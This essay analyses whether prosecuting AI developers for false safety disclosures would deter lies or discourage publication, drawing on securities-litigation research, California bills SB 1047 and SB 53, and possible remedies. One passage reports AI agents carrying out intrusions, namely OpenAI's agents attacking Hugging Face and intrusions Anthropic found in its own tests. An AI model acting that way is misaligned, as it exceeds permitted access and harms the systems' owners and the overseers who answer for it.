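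Developers are still making reassuring statements outside the filing. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused his employer of irresponsibility, Anthropic defended itself by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A claim to have the "strongest safeguards" is probably puffery, unless the company names a measure on which it beats its competitors, but the claims about testing are specific enough to check. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, supported Coxon and put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said that the risk from current models was low, so his view does not contradict a claim that today's models have adequate safeguards. In its registration statement, Anthropic acknowledges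 that there is concern within the company about existential risk.

Some critics think that developers exaggerate the danger. In *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, The Star quotes the academic Gary Marcus, who dismissed both companies' talk of slowing down as "pre-IPO marketing", and David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, who accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". These accusations are about motive, and a true warning is not fraud merely because it impresses investors. But inventing a danger could be fraud. If a developer told investors that its model could design a new virus when its tests had shown that it could not, the warning would amount to a false claim about capability, since a frightening model may also look valuable. OpenAI has predicted that AI systems able to design their successors with little human involvement will arrive by March 2028. That forecast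 would be a lie only if the company did not believe it.

Investors can also be misled about how much a developer will spend on safety. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's filing plays down how much the company is willing to bear in costs for safety. If executives had privately decided to give up a large share of future profits by holding back a dangerous model, investors would want to know. Anthropic does tell them on the first page of its prospectus that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It also warns that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). These passages make it difficult to argue that the company presented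 itself as an ordinary business, even if it said little about what its principles might cost.

Listing on a stock exchange exposes a developer to securities fraud charges over its everyday safety statements and brings further duties. The chief executive and finance chief must certify the company's quarterly and annual reports, and either can face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a report they know does not meet the legal requirements. System cards carry no such certificate. The certificate mainly concerns the accounts, but it also covers compliance with the SEC's reporting rules, which require companies to disclose important risks.

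## Whether prosecution would deter lies or discourage disclosure

A developer with an alarming test result can publish it, lie about it or say nothing. Fraud law punishes the lie but mostly does not punish silence. Supporters of prosecution think the threat of prison would make executives tell the truth, while critics think it would make everyone, including honest people, publish less. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends a good deal on the consequences a developer faces for staying silent.

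### Fines, prison and the odds of punishment

One argument for prosecuting individuals is that a company can treat a fine as a business expense. Toyota believed it had saved more than $100 million by avoiding a recall in 2007, and seven years later it paid $1.2 billion for hiding defects. But a manager in 2007 who put the chance of such a penalty below about 8 per cent would still have expected concealment to save money. Shareholders also bear the fine, often after the managers responsible have moved on.

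An executive has to serve a prison sentence herself, but the threat may not deter her if prison seems unlikely. Suppose she would earn a $2 million bonus by hiding a failed test, and would give up $50 million to avoid five years in prison. On those figures, the threat outweighs the bonus only if she puts the chance of prison above 4 per cent. Few people calculate like this, and some would find even a 1 per cent chance terrifying, but the likelihood of prison clearly affects how well the threat deters.

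The criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on ordinary crime found much more consistent support for the idea that the risk of getting caught deters people than for the idea that longer sentences do. For corporate fraud, that risk is probably low. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm whose collapse in 2002 exposed those companies to unusual scrutiny. They estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light.

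*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime in general, grouping them into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy, and several measures used together. Among the measures used alone, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that effect varied with the type of study. Combined measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The researchers favoured regular inspections that include some industry cooperation or education, along with other measures.

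This evidence is fairly weak. The research body 3ie has low confidence in the review, though it has high confidence in an earlier one by the same team. Criminologist John Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) welcomed the work but noted that the studies had limits for most of its tests. The review also covers corporate crime in general, so it does not show what would deter lies. And since executives seldom go to prison, researchers may have had few cases in which to look for an effect.

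Still, these findings don't seem to support relying on an occasional high-profile trial. A developer would probably worry more about someone who compared its system cards with its test logs every year and could refer suspicious cases to prosecutors. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 come closest to this.

### Why an executive might not expect charges

The cases of Toyota, Cruise and Boeing, in which the companies paid and nobody went to prison, would not frighten an executive much.

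The Justice Department's policy of tying corporate charges to individual ones could strengthen deterrence if it leads prosecutors to pursue more individuals, but it will weaken deterrence if they just drop cases against companies. Another policy, which the department's Criminal Division revised in May 2025, may deter more. Under it, the division promises not to prosecute a company that promptly reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. This gives a board that discovers a false system card a strong reason to hand over the emails of whoever wrote it.

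Presidential pardons weaken deterrence. The day after he pardoned Trevor Milton of Nikola, President Trump commuted the sentence of Carlos Watson, the founder of Ozy Media, whom a jury had convicted of defrauding investors and who was about to report to prison. An executive can't count on clemency, and both men first went through a trial. But an executive with money and political friends may reasonably think her risk is lower than the statute suggests. A president cannot pardon state crimes, so New York's laws against filing false documents would still apply to her.

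### How punishing lies can produce silence

Prosecution could discourage disclosure even if courts never convicted innocent people, because any figure a developer publishes might be wrong and lead to an investigation. If a system card contains 200 figures and each has a one in 200 chance of being wrong, cards like it will contain one error on average. Prosecutors who find an error can investigate whether anyone knew about it, which may take years of subpoenas and legal fees even if nobody did. A developer that says only that it takes safety seriously gives them nothing to investigate, and leaving a subject out entirely is usually lawful unless a law requires publication.

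Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives dangerous help with biology. Publishing the result would cost it $30 million in lost sales. Saying nothing would cost it $5 million, because some customers would become suspicious. Publishing a false, reassuring result would cost nothing at first, but the developer would lose $500 million if prosecutors caught it.

Under weak enforcement, the chance of getting caught is 0.5 per cent, so the expected cost of lying is $2.5 million (0.005 × $500 million). Under strong enforcement, the chance is 8 per cent and the expected cost is $40 million. Where the law requires publication, staying silent adds an expected penalty of $40 million.

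| Rules | Lie | Say nothing | Publish the result | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak enforcement, voluntary publication | $2.5 million | $5 million | $30 million | Lie |
| Strong enforcement, voluntary publication | $40 million | $5 million | $30 million | Say nothing |
| Weak enforcement, compulsory publication | $2.5 million | $45 million | $30 million | Lie |
| Strong enforcement, compulsory publication | $40 million | $45 million | $30 million | Publish |

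Stronger enforcement alone stops a developer from lying about a dangerous result, but the developer can stay silent, so the public still does not learn about it. A duty to publish is also not enough by itself, because the developer can satisfy it with a false report. Honest disclosure becomes the developer's best option only when the two are combined.

The table leaves out the chance that prosecutors mistake an honest error for a lie. If publishing honestly carried a 1 per cent chance of the same $500 million loss, its expected cost would be $35 million, still the cheapest choice under the last set of rules. At 3 per cent it would be $45 million, and lying would again be cheapest. The requirement to prove intent therefore protects honest developers and preserves their reason to be honest.

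The figures are invented, and real companies have other reasons to tell the truth, such as staff who would resign over a lie. But the low penalty for silence is a real weakness in the current laws. In the example, one maximum penalty under SB 53 would raise the cost of silence from $5 million to at most $6 million, still far less than the cost of publishing.

### What companies did when the risk of lawsuits changed

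No one has measured how the threat of prosecution affects what AI developers publish. The closest evidence is decades of accounting research on how shareholder lawsuits affect what companies tell investors, especially in earnings forecasts. Those lawsuits are civil, not criminal, and the studies' findings conflict.

*Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2008) examined 827 shareholder class actions over companies' disclosures, filed between 1996 and 2005. After being sued, companies were less likely to forecast their earnings or hold a conference call about them. The forecasts they still issued did not extend as far ahead, were less likely to include numbers and gave wider ranges. These forecasts were no less accurate than before, so the companies had not become worse at forecasting. The researchers concluded that litigation encourages companies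 to cut back on statements for which they may later be held accountable.

Companies had some reason to fear disclosure. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) found that companies that said more in press releases and conference calls did worse when shareholders sued them. According to the abstract of *Disclosure and the outcome of securities litigation*, judges were more likely to let a case proceed if the company had published more.

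If legal risk discourages disclosure, reducing that risk should lead companies to disclose more. Congress tried this in 1995 by creating a safe harbour that shields companies from private suits over forecasts if they label them as forecasts and include meaningful warnings. It does not apply to criminal charges or initial public offerings, so it would not help a developer selling shares to the public for the first time.

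Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, studied 523 computer and drug companies. After the law passed, more of them issued forecasts, and they issued them more often. The increase was largest among the companies most at risk of a lawsuit, which suggests that the law caused it. Their forecasts were no less accurate than before. Richard Rosen, in a law review article written two and a half years after the law passed, asserted that the safe harbour had "wholly failed" to produce more forecasts and had mostly written existing case law into a statute. The 2001 study's forecast counts are better evidence than Rosen's impression, at least for these industries.

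Other studies found the reverse. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, issued a ruling that made it harder for shareholders to sue. Joel Houston and three colleagues compared 467 companies in its territory with similar companies elsewhere, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019). Before the ruling, both groups issued about the same number of forecasts. Three years later, the Ninth Circuit companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5. When the Supreme Court largely reversed the change in 2007, the Ninth Circuit companies became more likely to issue forecasts again.

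The Supreme Court created a similar natural experiment in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), when it ruled that investors who had bought shares on foreign exchanges could not sue under the main American securities fraud law. The ruling greatly reduced the legal risk for foreign companies whose shares also trade in the United States. For example, it cut an estimated $9 billion jury verdict against the French company Vivendi by about $7 billion. Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues (2019) found in *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure* that companies affected by *Morrison* volunteered less information afterwards, whether the news was good or bad.

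Companies say more when they are more likely to face a lawsuit because shareholders also sue over silence. A company with a bad quarter coming must reveal it within weeks, and if it gave no warning, investors may claim that it hid the problem. Warning investors early helps protect the company from that claim.

In *Does litigation change managers' beliefs* (2021), Mary Brooke Billings and her co-authors used this point to reconcile many of the findings. They studied 654 suits over earnings disclosures filed between 2001 and 2015, 43 per cent of which accused managers of failing to give a warning. Like Rogers and Van Buskirk, they found that sued companies issued fewer forecasts overall, but the decline was in forecasts of good news. The companies forecast bad news more often and earlier than before, and many that had never issued forecasts began to do so.

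The companies were therefore becoming more cautious, roughly what supporters of prosecution want from AI developers. But the comparison is seriously flawed because a company cannot hide a bad quarter for long, whereas a developer can keep a worrying test result private for years. Shareholder suits also punish some kinds of silence that criminal fraud law does not. Prosecution might therefore reduce false reassurance without producing early warnings.

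Voluntary reports on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters are a closer match for system cards, because they are also hard for outsiders to check. *Does Expected Shareholder Litigation Affect Corporate ESG Reporting?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a study of these reports before and after *Morrison* by accounting professors Lijun Lei, Sydney Qing Shu and Wayne Thomas. Once the risk of lawsuits fell, the affected companies used more optimistic language and became less likely to publish a report or to pay an outsider to check one. The professors think companies had been publishing partly to build goodwill in case something went wrong and shareholders sued. Both effects were stronger where it was difficult to sue in the company's home country.

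These results suggest that the threat of liability makes voluntary reports more sober but not necessarily rarer. But none of these studies measured the effect of a possible prison sentence, which could easily frighten people more than a lawsuit that an insurer will probably settle.

More legal risk can also mean more warnings. Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that companies add cautionary language when the risk of lawsuits rises and do not remove it when the risk falls, so lists of dangers could keep growing. However, companies at greater risk also updated their warnings more from year to year and wrote them more readably.

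### What people write down inside the company

Fear of prosecution may make a company's internal records less candid even if its public reports do not suffer. In its case against SolarWinds and the company's security chief, the SEC quoted employees' messages about security weaknesses. A group of security officers and professional organisations warned the court that such cases would discourage staff from recording problems frankly and deter good people from taking the role. The SEC later dropped the case, but security officers had already seen a regulator use colleagues' complaints as evidence against a security chief.

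Their worry is reasonable, though they had an obvious interest in raising it. A red team has to be able to write "this safeguard is useless" without consulting a lawyer. If testers report their worst findings only by phone, the developer will find it harder to fix the problem and prosecutors will have less evidence of who knew. People who intend to conceal something may avoid records anyway, as Toyota's managers did when they cancelled the pedal change. A prosecutor can reduce the harm to honest staff by charging the person who published a falsehood rather than the one who wrote a warning about it.

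### The perjury clause in SB 1047

Californians argued about many of these issues in 2024, when legislators considered SB 1047, an AI safety bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to a June analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a developer would have had to submit a certificate of compliance each year under penalty of perjury, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

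The certificate had to describe the nature and magnitude of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, and assess the risk that the developer's precautions would not be enough. The signatory had to explain how she had checked compliance, including what material she had reviewed. The developer had to submit another sworn certificate within 30 days of releasing a model. An earlier version of the bill let developers claim an exemption by swearing before training that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. Chris Lengerich, a startup founder, said it was impossible to know a model's capabilities in advance, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

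Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*). The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called this "categorically false" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He wrote that perjury requires a knowing lie, so honest mistakes and wrong predictions about a model are not perjury.

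The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied with a better argument. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, but objected that the certificate required judgements about vague subjects, such as the magnitude of possible harms. Officers might fear charges for leaving out a risk, so their lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of, making the document less useful. The firm cited research finding that, beyond a certain point, more disclosure in financial reports makes analysts' decisions worse.

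Wiener was right about the law, since an officer who left out a danger she had never thought of would not have committed perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) adds that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win, because intent is so hard to prove. It argues that the penalty mostly reminds people that they must tell the truth. It also reports a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

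Section 125 of the California Penal Code gives the critics a little more support. It treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An officer who swore without qualification that her precautions would prevent any disaster might therefore have had reason to worry, although a sincere belief would probably still protect her. She could avoid the problem by describing her uncertainty, which the public would want her to do anyway.

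The prediction about long lists of dangers is harder to dismiss, because a list of forty remote dangers can be completely true and the threat of perjury would not shorten it. The bill's requirement to describe the testing behind the certificate would have helped by showing readers which dangers the developer had taken seriously enough to study.

Wiener removed the clause in August 2024. Writing for a group sponsoring the bill, Nathan Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that sworn certificates would become "statements of compliance" sent to the attorney general. He said these would fall under existing law on giving false documents to a public agency. Brookings describes the replacement as civil liability and doubts that the change would have mattered much. But an officer who lied in a statement of compliance might still have faced charges under Section 115 of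 the Penal Code, which a court had applied to false fishing records.

The same amendments required developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions for safety and confidentiality. The new version therefore increased public disclosure while weakening the penalties for lying. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

### What developers disclose now

AI developers were becoming less open before any state sued one over its safety claims. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades the companies behind the largest AI models on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored highest, and xAI and Midjourney lowest.

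Changes to the index may explain part of the fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) raised the standard for several indicators and scored four of the 13 companies for the first time. It also covers much besides safety, such as training data. The index appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show how that law has changed what developers publish. It also isn't evidence that fear of prosecution silenced anyone, since competition is a simpler explanation for keeping training methods secret.

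More of what developers disclose now goes to officials and selected experts. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly focus on disclosure behind closed doors. For example, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that legislators removed SB 53's requirement that developers publish their assessments of the risks of using their own models internally, which left only the confidential summaries. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections.

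Anthropic redacted METR's evidence about the pace of its research. Redaction is more honest than leaving out the subject, but readers have to take the conclusions on trust.

Some AI companies have made embarrassing disclosures despite the legal risk. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions it had not previously noticed. Meta made a similar disclosure in August, according to Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026). By then, state attorneys general were already demanding records from OpenAI. The companies may have feared that the facts would come out anyway, but the same fear leads companies to warn investors about a bad quarter.

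### Remedies for lying and for silence

Lawmakers have several ways to reduce the chilling effect or strengthen deterrence, and few of them do both.

| Remedy | Effect on lying | Effect on silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good-faith exception | Little, since deliberate lies remain punishable | Makes publishing safer, but silence costs no more than before |
| Protection like the Y2K act's | Somewhat weaker deterrence, because private suits become harder to win | Encourages voluntary publication |
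| Confidential reporting | Officials can compare reports with later events | Officials learn more, but the public may not |
| Mandatory disclosure | Tempts some developers to lie, but produces claims that others can check | Makes silence unlawful |
| Whistleblower protection | Raises the chance of getting caught | Can expose results that managers hid |
| Sworn certificates | Raise the stakes for whoever signs | Little, and may produce long lists of dangers |
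| An offence of failing to prevent harm | No direct effect | Rewards careful records, though not publication |

A good-faith exception would change little in a criminal fraud case, where honest belief is already a defence. It matters more for civil claims, as in SB 53, and for reassuring a cautious lawyer deciding whether to approve a system card.

Congress went further in 1998, when companies feared that older computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Businesses needed to know whether their suppliers' systems would work, but the suppliers feared lawsuits if their answers proved wrong. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act protected such statements in civil suits unless the plaintiff proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that the speaker knew the statement was false, intended to mislead or was reckless about its accuracy. Companies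 could also label a statement a "Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure", and opponents then generally could not use it in a civil suit to prove whether its claims were true.

The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act did not cover documents filed with the SEC or protect companies from government enforcement actions. Legislators could copy these limits in a law on AI test results so that prosecutors would lose nothing, but people harmed by a model might lose useful evidence against its developer. The comparison is also imperfect because everyone knew that January 1, 2000 would soon reveal which Y2K statements were true, whereas a false claim about a model's dangers may go untested for years. Customers were also pressing suppliers for answers, so it is hard to say how much the act itself achieved.

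Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others in aviation, and removed their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally does not punish a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could collect reports of failed safeguards from developers that would never publish them. It would help a customer choose between two models only if officials published the lessons in enough detail.

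Mandatory disclosure deals with silence most directly, but it needs credible enforcement against false reports, as the example with the $500 million penalty shows. Whistleblowers can help with that enforcement. When their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects. An insider who has seen the test logs can expose a lie that an outside expert would miss. Rewards could also make executives share bad results with fewer colleagues, but a developer would find that hard to keep up because the people who repair the model need to know what is wrong with it.

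Slabe proposes a new offence modelled on Britain's law against failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company had developed it and put it into use, even if only internally. They would not have to prove that anyone lied or that any employee had a guilty mind. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

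This offence would cover dangerous models that a developer never sells, which fraud law mostly misses. It would also give developers a reason to test thoroughly and keep the results, because an untested safeguard is hard to defend as reasonable. But a result showing that a safeguard had failed would be the prosecution's best evidence, so some developers might prefer not to run the test. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes that the offence would change how companies behave. If a case reached trial, the company would have to defend its precautions in public, but the harm would already have happened.
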